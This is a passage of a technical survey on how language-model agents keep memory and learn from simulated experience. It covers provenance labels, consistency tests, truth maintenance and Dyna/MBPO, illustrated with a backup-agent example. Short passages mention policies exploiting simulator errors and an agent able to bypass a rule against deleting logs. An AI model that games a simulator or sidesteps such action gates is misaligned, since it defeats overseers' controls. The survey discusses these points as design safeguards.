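The final review explains only part of the improvement. Adding it raised success from 87.1% to 88.6% on retail tasks the agents had already attempted. Building the memory took 1.85 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as direct self-reflection. The method also requires several attempts from the same starting point. The backup agent can't repeat last night's failure four times, but it may be able to reproduce the failure on a copy of the system.

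These results seem to conflict with the drop in success when screened rules were added to Anti-Persistence, but the two studies used different models, tasks and reviewers, and neither tested the other's method. Zhu and colleagues froze the memory before testing, so they did not examine whether the few remaining errors multiply over months of use.

### Automatic consistency tests

A consistency test is quicker than a review. In *ConsistencyGate*, a model extracts a fact from a text, such as a conversation or a tool output. The software then shows the fact and the supporting text to the model five times and asks for a score each time. A score of 0 means that the text contradicts the fact or gives it no support, and 1 means that it fully supports it. The software stores the fact if the average is at least 0.7:

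(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) / 5 ≥ 0.7

Suppose the text is the backup log. "The backup hit a write error at 02:00" should score close to 1. The log contains only the error, so "the disk was full" should score much lower, and the test would keep that statement out of memory. The test would reject even a good guess if it were stated as fact, because a guess goes beyond its source. It can catch a summary that adds something to the log, but it can't identify which of the agent's guesses are worth keeping.

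Asking the model to score each fact more than once makes little difference. On the synthetic benchmark, going from one score to ten raised the share of stored facts that were correct by at most 1.3 percentage points. The same model tends to repeat its judgement, so its scores are far from independent.

The researchers built three benchmarks in which half of the candidate facts were false. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B.

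| Benchmark | Source of the facts | False facts among those stored | Correct facts stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemContam | Five short invented texts | 1.2% | 100% |
| LoCoMo-Contam | Ten long conversations | 34.1% | 58% |
| MSC-Contam | Twenty shorter conversations | 36.7% | 93% |

The near-perfect result on MemContam is a best case because its texts are short and clear, and some of the false facts could end with the words "which is incorrect". The conversations in LoCoMo-Contam and MSC-Contam are harder because the evidence for a fact may be indirect or scattered over many messages. On LoCoMo-Contam, the test rejected 42% of the correct facts. On MSC-Contam, it kept most of the correct facts but also stored about 22 of the 41 false ones, a count inferred from the percentages. Stronger models did better. With Llama 3.3 70B, false facts made up 19.0% of those stored on LoCoMo-Contam, and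 the test kept 68% of the correct ones.

Even these results depend on favourable conditions. In the conversation benchmarks, the software checked each candidate against the agent's memory, to which the researchers had already added all the correct facts. Any candidate that contradicted the truth therefore also contradicted something in memory. A working agent's memory may lack the relevant facts, so the same check could miss false candidates.

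Suppose the backup agent blamed a full disk in three old notes and mentioned a failing drive in none. A new note blaming the disk would pass the test, while a correct note blaming the drive would fail. The old notes all came from the same guess, so agreement with them is not evidence that the disk is full. The simpler majority test that Chen and colleagues tried failed in the same way.

Sampling a model several times does not solve this either. Choi and colleagues cite earlier work in which independent samples from language models contained the same errors. *ConsistencyGate* describes consistency as "a proxy for correctness" and recommends the test mainly for facts from documents and tool outputs, where the software can compare the candidate with the original source instead of the agent's memory. A pass is then evidence that the candidate matches the source, which is useful even though the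 source may be wrong.

### Choosing a rule for the backup agent's guess

How strict an admission rule should be depends on how much harm a wrong lesson does compared with the benefit of a correct one. The review figures from Zhu and colleagues allow a rough calculation. Of every 100 candidate lessons in their pool, 80 were correct and 20 wrong. After review by both models, 65.6 correct and 2.4 wrong lessons would remain. Let b be the average benefit of using a correct lesson and h the average harm of using a wrong one, both compared with working without the lesson. If the agent uses every stored lesson equally often, the totals are:

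store everything: 80b − 20h

store after review: 65.6b − 2.4h

store no lessons: 0

Leaving aside the resources it takes, review is better than storing everything when h is more than about 0.8 times b. A designer should therefore usually want a review even if a wrong lesson does no more harm than a correct one does good. Storing no lessons is best when h is more than about 27 times b. The harm could easily be that large if a wrong lesson leads the backup agent to delete the only evidence of a failing drive, since a correct lesson may save only a few minutes.

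Frequent reuse multiplies benefit and harm equally, so it doesn't change these thresholds. It does make review more worthwhile, because the designer reviews a lesson once and benefits each time the agent uses it. Outside feedback, such as a command's output or a user's answer, can change the choice altogether by replacing the guess with an observation.

The table combines the three considerations. It is a judgement, as no study has compared all these cases.

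| Cost of an error | Outside feedback | Expected reuse | What to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Available | Low | The trajectory and its outcome |
| Low | Available | High | The trajectory, and the lesson once feedback supports it |
| Low | Unavailable | Low | The trajectory only |
| Low | Unavailable | High | The trajectory, and the lesson if independent reviewers approve it |
| High | Available | Low | The trajectory and the result of a check, but no lesson |
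| High | Available | High | The trajectory and the result of a check, and the lesson only after both feedback and review support it |
| High | Unavailable | Low or high | The trajectory only, with the guess marked as an open question |

The backup agent's guess that the disk might be full could do serious harm if it is wrong, because the agent might delete logs in response. The agent can check the guess with one command that shows the free space. The guess is unlikely to be reused, because the cause of a single failure seldom matters for long. The agent should therefore run the command and store its output with the time of the check, since a disk checked in the morning may have been more or less full at 02:00.

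If the session ends before the agent can check its guess, the last row of the table applies. The software should keep the write error and the rest of the trajectory, and label the guess as an unanswered question. Adding "might" to the guess is not enough by itself, because Kwon found that models ignored such hedges when calculating with a stored value.

The agent also imagined that deleting old logs would let the next backup succeed. It can't test this directly without deleting something, so this prediction should not become a lesson. "After a write error, check the free space before deleting anything" is a much better candidate. The agent could use it after every write error and learn from later failures whether the check helps. If the lesson is useless, the agent runs one unnecessary command after each error.

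## Labelling records by origin and isolating hypotheses

An agent can keep an unchecked guess without later mistaking it for a fact if its memory preserves where the guess came from and what it depends on. This information needs to be stored in separate fields, which software can copy from one record to the next without a model rewriting them. Hedged wording isn't enough, because the next summary may drop the "might".

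### The fields of a record

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing in agents, recommends that every memory include the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, the operation that produced it, a level of confidence and a history of updates. Some commercial products already store much of this. SurrealDB, a database with a memory for agents, requires a source field in every record of a fact, according to its documentation, *Provenance and traceability*. The field holds the kind of source (such as a conversation, a document or a model's reflection), the exact position of the quoted passage, a level of trust and any earlier records from which the record was derived.

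Six fields are enough for the backup example. In the table, F stands for the assumption that the disk was full at 02:00, and L for the assumption that the old logs take up enough space to matter.

| Field | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The backup hit a write error at 02:00. | The disk was full at 02:00. | With the old logs deleted, the next backup succeeds. |
| Kind of origin | Observed: tool output | Generated: guess | Generated: simulated outcome |
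| Source | Backup log, line 212 | Agent's reasoning, step 3 | Agent's reasoning, step 5 |
| Time written | 08:05 | 08:06 | 08:07 |
| Parents | None | Record 1 (prompted by) | Record 2 (assumes) |
| Assumptions | None | F | F and L |

The content of record 2 doesn't include the word "might", but the record's origin field marks it as a guess, so the software can add "might" whenever it shows the record to a model. The link from record 2 to record 1 is labelled "prompted by" rather than "supported by" because the write error only gave the agent the idea.

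The software that runs the agent's commands can fill in most of these fields and label everything the model writes as generated. The model only has to make finer distinctions, such as whether a record is a guess or a plan, and a mistake there can't label a guess as an observation. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a riskier arrangement for conversations, in which a model classifies each utterance as an observation, a hypothesis or one of six other operations.

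### What a summary inherits

Suppose a model condenses the three records into "the disk was full and deleting logs fixed it". The software labels this line as generated, lists all three records as its parents, and copies F and L into its assumptions. The wording is still false, but a program that reads the record can now trace it to one write error and two unchecked assumptions.

A record needs room for more than one source, because a model may combine several in a single sentence. Zep (2026), a company that sells memory for agents, gives a medical example in *How Zep tracks provenance in agent memory*. Its product might retrieve "Patient has a penicillin allergy", a sentence that a model wrote from a clinical record, a laboratory report and something the patient typed into a chat. The sentence matches none of the three word for word, so searching for its text would not find them. Zep therefore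 links each fact to every source that contributed to it. When the software merges the entries for "J. Smith" and "John Smith" as the same person, it keeps the links from both.

A fact may have several sources, only some of them trustworthy, and Zep lets each application decide how to treat such a fact. An allergy warning should appear if even one source mentions the allergy, because missing it could be dangerous. A note that the patient has consented to an operation should count only if every source is verified. Likewise, the backup agent should warn about a failing drive on the basis of a single observation, but should delete logs only if observations support every part of its reason for doing so.

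Links also make it possible to count evidence properly. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes following each record's links back to its roots, the records that have no parents, and keeping only the roots that the designer's policy accepts. If R(u) and R(v) are the accepted roots of records u and v, the two records are independent only if:

R(u) ≠ ∅, R(v) ≠ ∅ and R(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅

Each record must have at least one accepted root, and the records must have no accepted roots in common. Suppose the agent has written three notes that give a full disk as the cause, all derived from record 2. If the software follows every link, it traces all three notes to the same write error and counts them as one source. If it follows only links that mark real support, it finds no observed root for the notes and counts zero independent observations behind them. A disk check would raise that count to one.

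However, separate roots don't guarantee independence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that agents that share a model family, a collection of documents or a tool may provide much less independent information than the number of their messages suggests. The paper also finds that a model is more likely to adopt another source's error if it already considered that wrong answer plausible, so a repeated guess is especially persuasive to the kind of model that made it.

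Giving a reviewer the original material doesn't solve the problem either. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read the same feed drew a false connection between true pieces of evidence. Groups of these agents accepted the resulting rumour more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or deferred to a judge who could see the original evidence. The paper suggests recording which connections an agent added itself, and the "prompted by" link does this for the backup agent.

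### Separate stores and suppositions

The simplest way to isolate guesses is to store them separately from observations. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a system with one store for raw material, one for facts tied to their sources, and one for conclusions that the agent may revise. *Eywa* (2026) describes a similar division between evidence, which software never rewrites, and beliefs derived from it, which can be corrected, replaced or rejected. In both systems, a wrong conclusion can't overwrite the observation that would show it to be wrong.

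But an agent that plans has to combine guesses with facts. To work out whether deleting logs would help, the backup agent needs both its guess about the disk and the observed size of a backup. *Consider the Source* (Cosmides and Tooby, 2000) proposes an account of how human minds reason safely with such mixtures. It begins with a simpler mind that treats everything it has stored as true. Such a mind cannot mark information as false or doubtful and can only overwrite or forget it. A memory made of plain sentences has the same limitation.

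In their account, people can also place information under a scope operator, a mental marker such as "suppose that", "she claims that" or "in autumn", which limits where they can use the information. They reason normally within that scope. Othello can suppose that Desdemona was unfaithful with Cassio and conclude that Cassio has betrayed him, but that conclusion has to stay inside the supposition until he has evidence for the supposition. Such evidence discharges the supposition, and its conclusions become ordinary beliefs.

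An action can also discharge a supposition by making it true. A hunter may reason that a monkey in a tree would be trapped if a certain branch were gone. Breaking the branch turns that reasoning into a plan. Cosmides and Tooby argue that without this kind of separation, people could remember a plan as something they had done and a simulation as something that had happened. They cite a patient who, after an operation on the brain's cingulate region, remembered having tea with his wife and then worked out that she had not visited that day.

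They also suggest that people stop keeping track of a fact's source once the fact seems well established, because remembering sources takes effort. If the source later proves wrong, people can't correct the conclusions they drew from it, because they no longer remember which ones those were. Software has less reason to forget, since storing a link uses few resources compared with running the model that wrote the fact.

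The evidence for this account of the mind is mostly indirect. In an experiment by Gerrig and Prentice (1991), people read a story that contained claims such as "Most forms of mental illness are contagious". They were faster to judge whether a claim was true in the real world when it contradicted what they knew than when it agreed. Cosmides and Tooby take this as a sign that people store doubtful claims separately, but the difference in speed could have other causes. Whether the idea works in software doesn't depend on whether human minds work this way.

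### Truth maintenance

Computer scientists had already built programs that isolate suppositions. A truth maintenance system records which conclusions depend on which premises. According to *PACMI* (2026), each belief in Doyle's 1979 version has one or more justifications. When a belief loses its last justification, the system withdraws it and whatever depends on it.

Such a system marks each statement as believed or not believed, so it can hold only one consistent picture at a time. This was a problem for de Kleer, who had earlier worked on a program for finding faults in electronic circuits. The program assumed that each component worked, predicted the measurements, and looked for contradictions. To find the faulty component, it had to compare several incompatible explanations at once. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) solves this by labelling each statement with the sets of assumptions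 from which it follows.

For the backup agent, let N be the assumption that the network connection dropped. The table shows each statement's label before and after the agent finds a monitoring record of 60 GB free at 02:00, which rules out F.

| Statement | Label at first | Label without F |
|---|---|---|
| The backup hit a write error at 02:00. | No assumption needed | No assumption needed |
| The disk was full at 02:00. | {F} | None left |
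| Deleting the old logs would let the next backup succeed. | {F, L} | None left |
| The old logs take up more than 8 GB. | {L} | {L} |
| The drive is not to blame for the error. | {F} or {N} | {N} |
| A backup over a working connection would succeed. | {N} | {N} |

The software removes every set that contains F. The guess and the prediction about deleting logs then have no set left, so the software withdraws both, without needing a model to detect the connection between them. It keeps the observation and the conclusions that never relied on F. It also keeps the statement about the drive, because that follows from N as well.

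The agent could have compared the two explanations before it found the monitoring record. A statement holds under a chosen group of assumptions if that group contains at least one of the statement's assumption sets. The prediction about the logs therefore holds under F and L but not under L and N. If the error had only one cause, F and N contradict each other, and the software records {F, N} as a combination to avoid, which de Kleer calls a "nogood". It can still keep the conclusions that follow from either assumption alone.

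*Grounded Continuation* shows that once the links exist, software can find what to retract in time proportional to the size of the record, without calling a model. Finding the links in ordinary text is harder. PACMI applies truth maintenance to agents' notes, but people supplied the links in its benchmark. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) uses a model to extract them from dialogue, although the model receives only part of the store.

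Software could instead list everything the agent read before writing a note, but *MemShift* (2026) found that such a list only approximates what the note depends on. An agent may read twenty notes and use one, or rely on an assumption from its training that isn't in any of them. It is therefore best to record F and L when the agent makes these assumptions.

### Claims that must cite a quotation

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, built a memory system called MemIR around the idea of source monitoring. It processes a conversation in five steps:

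1. Software divides the conversation into pages and the pages into spans, which preserve the original words.
2. A model extracts retrieval cues from the spans, such as names, times and events. Each cue must cite the span it came from.
3. A model writes claims, the only records that count as facts. Each claim must cite one to three spans.
4. Keyword and similarity searches look for matches among all these records. A match on a span or a cue leads to the claims linked to it, and the software discards any match that leads to no claim.
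5. A model selects the most useful claims, usually up to six. The answering model receives them with their quotations and times, and should reply "insufficient evidence" if they don't settle the question.

In one example, a search finds both an earlier plan to meet at 3 PM and a later message moving the meeting to 4 PM. MemIR gives the model the later message as direct evidence and the earlier plan only as background, so the model answers 4 PM.

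Jin and colleagues tested MemIR on BEAM-100K, a set of 400 questions about 20 conversations of roughly 100,000 tokens each. It averaged 48.3 out of 100, compared with 40.7 for the next-best system, SimpleMem, and came first in all ten categories. One of its largest gains was in contradiction resolution, where it scored 32.3 against 20.6. It scored only 37.5 on questions that the conversation could not answer, so it often failed to recognise that the evidence was insufficient.

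On LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long conversations, a model judged MemIR's answers best on single-fact, time-related and open-ended questions. MemIR did worse on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. On these it scored 70.2 with GPT-4.1-mini, behind four other systems, the best of which scored 74.8. With GPT-4.1 it scored 71.7, against 75.2 for SimpleMem. Jin and colleagues conclude that MemIR organises evidence well but leaves the reasoning across claims to the answering model. MemIR's results also depend heavily on the choice of model. With the smaller Qwen3-14B, its average on BEAM-100K was only about 30.

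The researchers removed four parts in turn to find out which mattered. Without claims, the model had to infer facts from fragments and tended to confuse a passage on the right topic with one that answered the question. Without cues, it had more trouble telling people and dates apart. Allowing matches to bypass the claims let unsupported material into the answers, and separating the selected claims from their quotations left the model without the claims' context. None of these tests removed only the requirement to cite a span, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from tracking sources and how much from better-organised notes.

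### When the quotation is the agent's own words

A verbatim quotation proves that someone wrote the words, but the writer may be the agent itself. If the backup agent tells the user "I think the disk was full", that sentence becomes a span like any other, and a claim can cite it.

MemIR makes this more likely to cause an error by instructing the model to write down "the underlying fact" and avoid claims that someone "said" or "asked" something. This keeps useless entries such as "Joanna shared a photo" out of the memory, but it could also turn the agent's remark into "The disk was full", with an accurate citation. The rule that every claim must cite a span can't prevent this, because it doesn't test whether the cited words establish the claim.

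*RealCompanion* (2026) measured how often a companion chatbot's own messages serve as evidence, using real conversations between people and a chatbot that has its own memory. Of 404 test items that required memory, 89 (22.0%) relied entirely on the chatbot's messages. In 65 of these, the task was to recall what the chatbot had said, so its messages were the right evidence. Of the 339 items that did not ask for this, 24 (7.1%) relied only on the chatbot's messages for a supposed fact about the person. The share was 17.2% for episodes and 1.8% for profile information. The chatbot may have been repeating something the person had told it earlier, so some of these may not be errors.

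A designer can close this gap by recording the author of every span and treating the agent's messages as evidence only of what the agent said. A claim about the disk would then need support from at least one span written by a tool or a person.

### Going back to the original record

MemIR gives the answering model the quotations along with the claims. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TierMem, a system that needs less computation because it consults the full history only when necessary. It stores the conversation in read-only pages of about 1,000 tokens, along with short summaries that link to those pages. For each question, a small model first decides whether the summaries are enough. If they aren't, the system reads the linked pages and searches further if needed. It can then add what it found to the summaries, with links to the supporting pages.

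On LoCoMo, TierMem answered 85.1% of questions correctly. Always reading the original pages gave 87.3%, and using only the summaries gave 75.5%. Of the errors made with summaries alone, 41% occurred because the information was missing and 29% because the summary was too general, as when "Sweden" had become "her home country". The paper reports that TierMem used 54.1% fewer input tokens than always reading the original pages. That figure excludes the tokens used to decide whether the summaries were enough, and including them reduces the saving to about 46%.

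The links improved accuracy modestly. Without them, TierMem had to search all the pages, and its accuracy fell from 85.1% to 83.6%. The whole drop came from questions for which it consulted the original pages, where accuracy fell from 81.7% to 77.5%. On LongMemEval, a benchmark with longer histories, TierMem scored 75.2%, compared with 80.8% for always reading the originals.

TierMem uses links to recover details, while Zep also uses them to restrict searches and delete information. When someone deletes a source, Zep removes a fact drawn from it only if no other source supports that fact, much as a statement in de Kleer's system survives while one of its sets remains. According to Zep, deletion doesn't rewrite summaries that other sources still support, so deleted information can persist in them.

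According to Zep's documentation, labels attached to messages in a conversation don't carry over to the facts that Zep extracts from them, so a fact extracted from a message labelled as agent-generated won't have that label. An application that needs these labels has to submit the text through a different function. The documentation describes how the product should behave but reports no tests of whether the labels prevent errors. Both TierMem and Zep will also preserve an agent's guess as faithfully as an observation if the guess is part of the original conversation.

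### Whether models take labels into account

The main objection to all these designs is that a model treats a label like any other text. In *The No-Seam Problem*, a post on an AI agent's blog, astral100 argues that source tags compete for attention with every other word in the input, and that a tag can disappear when a model paraphrases the tagged sentence. The post concludes that tags are still necessary, but that only comparison with an outside archive is reliable. Its evidence is five anecdotes, several of them agents' accounts of their own mistakes.

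Labels can have a large effect on whether models accept a statement. *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026) tested this by inserting a wrong assertion in Chinese after various English labels. Models adopted the assertion 93.8% of the time when the label was "Instruction:", 70.8% when it was "Reference:" and 13.0% when it was "Example:". The rate was 28.2% when a "Reference:" was placed inside an "Example:". Even 13% would be a high rate for accepting wrong assertions before an irreversible action.

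Ordinary wording may work better than a formal tag. In Kwon's access-request tests, agents granted 81% of requests when the note said "a user states" that Alice had clearance, the same rate as with no attribution. They granted none when it said "a user thinks" she had clearance, which expresses doubt as well as naming a source. A designer who wants a model to treat record 2 with caution should therefore show it as "the agent guessed that the disk was full and has not checked" rather than only tag it "source: agent".

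*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), a small pilot study, compared labelling information with withholding it. A small model answered 45 of 64 questions correctly from labelled records. When researchers added five summaries that contradicted the records and labelled them as lacking authority, the score fell to 32, as 17 right answers became wrong and 4 wrong ones became right. When software removed the summaries before the model could read them, the model's input was unchanged, so the score necessarily stayed at 45.

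This doesn't show that larger models would ignore such labels. The model was unreliable in other ways, changing its answer in 19 of 32 cases when the researchers swapped the order of the options. It still got 19 questions wrong when it saw only authorised records, so filtering out guesses doesn't ensure that a model interprets the remaining records correctly.

### Enforcing the rules in software

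The best reply to the objection is to let software apply the labels wherever it can, so the outcome doesn't depend on whether a model notices them. This can start when the agent writes to memory, where a database can reject any record without a source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives a statement even when nothing confirms the claim, so a label the agent makes up could be worse than none.

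The software can also filter searches by origin. Zep's *Memory security best practices* recommends applying the filter during the search rather than to its results. Suppose a search returns the eight most similar notes and seven of them are guesses. Filtering afterwards leaves one observation, even if the store contains five more that ranked slightly lower. Guesses are still useful for diagnosis, so the backup agent could retrieve them in a separate search when looking for causes and exclude them when justifying an action.

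The last safeguard applies when the agent acts. Zep's documentation says that memory is "evidence for a decision" and never permission to act. The model may propose an action, but the application should decide whether to allow it based on the user's permissions and the current state of the system. When the backup agent proposes deleting logs, for example, a program can look for a reading of the free space from the last ten minutes. If there is none, it blocks the deletion and checks the free space. Otherwise, it compares the reading with the 8 GB a backup needs.

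This works well because comparing two numbers requires no judgement. A program can check that a claim cites an observed record, but deciding whether the record supports the claim usually takes a model or a person. For irreversible actions, a designer should choose conditions that a program can test by itself and leave the agent no other way to perform the action, because an agent that can run any command can bypass a rule about deleting logs.

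## Planning and learning from simulated experience

Agents also imagine on purpose. Before choosing a repair, the backup agent could try twenty in a simulation of the server without losing any logs. On the real server, each attempt would take a night and might destroy evidence. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give similar reasons for training agents in simulation in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*: real attempts are slow and expensive, most environments cannot be reliably reset, and some actions, such as deleting an item on a website, are irreversible.

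Much of this training uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy. Many agents also keep value estimates. The estimate Q(s, a) predicts the total future reward after taking action a in state s. After each step, the agent corrects it:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

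Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action there. α sets the size of the correction, and γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The agent therefore corrects one estimate partly by using another. A replay buffer stores past steps, so the agent can learn from each one many times.

### Dyna

In 1990, Richard Sutton introduced Dyna, a design that learns from real and imagined steps in turn. It includes a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the next state and reward. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, describes a loop along these lines:

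1. Decide whether the next step will be real or hypothetical.
2. Pick a state (the current one, if the step is real) and choose an action.
3. Get the next state and reward from the world if the step is real, or from the simulator if it is hypothetical.
4. If the step is real, update the simulator.
5. Update the value estimates and the policy, using the same rule for both kinds of step.

Dyna learns how to act from both real and simulated experience, but it updates its model of the world only from real experience.

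Sutton tested the design in a small maze. An agent that took 100 hypothetical steps for every real one usually found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, an agent without simulation had learned only the last move before the goal, while the simulating agent had learned which moves to make in much of the maze.

A later version adds a bonus to actions that the agent has not tried for a long time. The bonus grows with the square root of the number of steps since the last real attempt, and imagined attempts don't reset the count. When Sutton opened a shortcut in a maze the agents already knew, only the version with this bonus found it. The drawback was that it occasionally took a detour to re-check old paths. The backup agent needs the same distinction, because simulating a disk check should not change the recorded time of the last real one.

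### How simulation errors accumulate

A simulator of a small maze can be perfect, because it can store the result of every move in a table. Most environments are too large for that, and a small error rate per step soon becomes a large one. If a simulator is right with probability p at each step, independently of the other steps, and never recovers from a mistake, it is right throughout n steps with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.95:

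- 5 steps: 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%
- 10 steps: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%
- 20 steps: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

The simulator would need to be about 99.5% accurate per step to get all 20 steps right 90% of the time. Simulating fewer steps at a time is usually easier. Four simulations of five steps also provide 20 steps of experience, and with 95% accuracy per step, each simulation is entirely right about 77% of the time, provided it starts from a state that really occurred.

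### Separate buffers and short simulations

Model-based policy optimisation, or MBPO, uses this approach. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, keep real and simulated steps in separate buffers:

1. Train the simulator on the real buffer only.
2. Take a step in the real environment and add it to the real buffer.
3. Pick many states at random from the real buffer. From each one, simulate k steps with the current policy, and add them to the simulated buffer.
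4. Improve the policy using the simulated buffer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and retrain the simulator at regular intervals.

*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that the real buffer both trains the simulator and supplies the starting states for simulations. If a simulated step were stored in the buffer by mistake, the simulator would learn from its own output, and later simulations could start from a state that never occurred.

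In this outline, the policy learns from simulated steps alone. Separate buffers also let a designer fix a mixing ratio, the share of real steps in each batch of training data. With a ratio of 0.25, a batch of 200 steps always contains 50 real ones. If a single buffer held 10,000 real steps and 390,000 simulated ones, a random batch of 200 would contain about five real steps, and fewer as more simulated steps were added.

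The choice of k involves a trade-off. Janner and colleagues derive a limit on how much worse a policy can do in reality than in these branched simulations. It depends on ε_π, which measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the real data, and ε_m, the simulator's error per step under the current policy. Apart from a constant factor, the limit is:

γᵏ⁺¹ε_π / (1 − γ)² + γᵏε_π / (1 − γ) + kε_m / (1 − γ)

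The first two terms shrink as k grows, because longer simulations depend less on where the old policy went. The third term grows with every simulated step. Comparing the limits for k and k + 1 steps shows that another step improves the guarantee as long as γᵏε_π > ε_m. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.10 and ε_m = 0.09, this holds for the first 11 steps. If ε_m were 0.10 or more, simulation would not improve the guarantee.

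A more cautious version of the limit assumes that the simulator's error rises by twice the change in policy. The condition then never holds, so the best k is 0. Janner and colleagues measured the error and found that it rose more slowly when the simulator had more training data, which justifies short simulations.

In tests, after 300,000 real steps, MBPO controlled a four-legged robot called Ant as well as a leading method without a learned simulator did after 3 million. Real steps are those taken in the benchmark's own physics engine, which the learned simulator imitates. On another robot, the best schedule lengthened the simulations from 1 to 15 steps during training, but single-step simulations gave much of the same benefit. Simulations of 200 steps did worse, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

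Short simulations also reduce the opportunity for model exploitation, in which a policy learns actions that succeed only because of errors in the simulator. Janner and colleagues checked one trained policy for this and found that its rewards in simulation and in the real environment were closely correlated.

### Values from states that cannot exist

Even one simulated step can do harm if it ends in an impossible state. *Hallucinating Value* (Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with Borderworld, a grid with a goal in the middle and a border that the agent can't enter. Moving west usually takes the agent one square to the left, so a learned simulator may predict the same move beside the border, which would put the agent inside the border. The agent has never been there, so its value estimate for that square is arbitrary.

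Suppose the estimate for the border square is still at its starting value of 1, while the agent has learned that moving west from the square beside it is worth 0. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, one simulated step west raises the estimate for that move to 0.5 × (0.9 × 1) = 0.45. If the agent then takes a real step into the square beside the border square, and the estimate for that step was also 0, it rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.45) ≈ 0.20. The false value has now spread through a real step. The agent can't reach the border square to correct the original error.

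Whether values spread in this way depends on the order of the updates. The simulator can run forwards from a real state or backwards, predicting which earlier state and action could have led to it. A one-step update uses the value of the very next state, while a multi-step update adds up the rewards along the path and uses only the value of the state at its end. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, compared the combinations in an extended version of the work:

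| Update order | Can a real state take its value from a simulated one? | Result in Borderworld |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards, one-step | Yes | Failed |
| Forwards, multi-step | Yes | Failed |
| Backwards, one-step, repeated | Yes, if the path leaves the real states and returns | Failed |
| Backwards, one-step, not repeated | No | Succeeded |
| Backwards, multi-step | No | Succeeded |

In the last two rows, information flows only from real states to simulated ones. The agent can still compute a wrong value for an impossible state, but it doesn't use that value to update the value of a real one.

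The researchers had planted the error in Borderworld, but they also tested simulators that had learned from data in three standard tasks. In two of the tasks, the three orders that had failed in Borderworld did worse than learning without any simulation. In the third, balancing a pole on a cart, two of them helped. The unrepeated backward update did poorly in one task, apparently because it passed information back too slowly. Backward multi-step updates did well in all three tasks when the simulator was fixed, although other orders sometimes matched them when the simulator kept learning.

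A falsely low value can be even harder to correct than a falsely high one, because the agent avoids the action and so never collects the observation that would show the mistake. If a simulation wrongly predicts that checking the disk will crash the server, the backup agent may never check the disk.

Another solution is to keep simulated outcomes out of the stored values. Aminmansour and colleagues cite a 2019 proposal by van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides to use forward simulation only for choosing the next action. This resembles writing guidance for one task and then discarding it. The agent has to simulate again for every decision, but an error in one simulation can't affect later decisions through the stored values.

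### Pooled success rates

An agent that keeps records in words can make the same mistake with a simple count. Suppose a repair has worked in 4 of 10 real attempts and 81 of 90 simulated ones. If the memory stores only successes and attempts, the repair looks 85% reliable:

(4 + 81) / (10 + 90) = 85%

The observed rate is 40%. With only ten attempts, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 17% to 69%, which still excludes 85%. If the repair worked 85% of the time, ten real attempts would produce four or fewer successes only about one time in 700.

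Adding more simulated attempts makes the pooled success rate a worse estimate. With 810 successes in 900 simulated attempts, the pooled rate rises to 89.5%, close to the simulator's own 90%, and the ten real attempts hardly affect it. The larger total also makes the estimate seem more certain.

With separate counts, the agent can see the gap between the 90% success rate in simulation and the 40% rate in real attempts, a sign that the simulator may be too optimistic about this repair. To check, the agent can simulate the ten failures it really tried to repair and compare each prediction with what happened. If the simulator predicts success in nine of those cases, it has a large bias, and the agent should also distrust the simulator's predictions for similar repairs.

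### Language-model agents trained in simulation

In recent work with language-model agents, another language model often simulates the environment by generating the web page or tool output that might follow the agent's action. In Chen and colleagues' DreamGym, this model also judges whether the agent has succeeded. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved after training with one reinforcement-learning method, averaged over three small models. WebArena-Lite consists of tasks on realistic websites.

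| Benchmark | 80,000 real steps | Simulated steps only | Simulated steps, then 5,000 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 64.4 | 63.8 | 72.5 |
| ALFWorld | 72.0 | 66.5 | 74.4 |
| WebArena-Lite | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.6 |

Training only in simulation almost matched training in the real environment on WebShop, fell short of it on ALFWorld, and beat it on WebArena-Lite, where large-scale practice is difficult. Adding a few real steps at the end gave the best results on WebShop and ALFWorld. The pattern was similar with a second training method, but the real steps helped less. The paper's text reports success above 30% on WebArena, but no figure in its results table is above 14.5%.

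The results in the middle column still depend on observations, because DreamGym's simulator had itself learned from recorded real attempts. DreamGym also keeps real and generated attempts in the same replay buffer. The buffer starts with real attempts, generated ones are added during training, and the simulator retrieves similar examples from it when predicting the next state. An invented web page could therefore serve as an example for inventing more pages. Removing the buffer lowered success on WebShop from 63.9% to 59.2%, so retrieval helps overall, but that test doesn't show whether the generated examples contributed.

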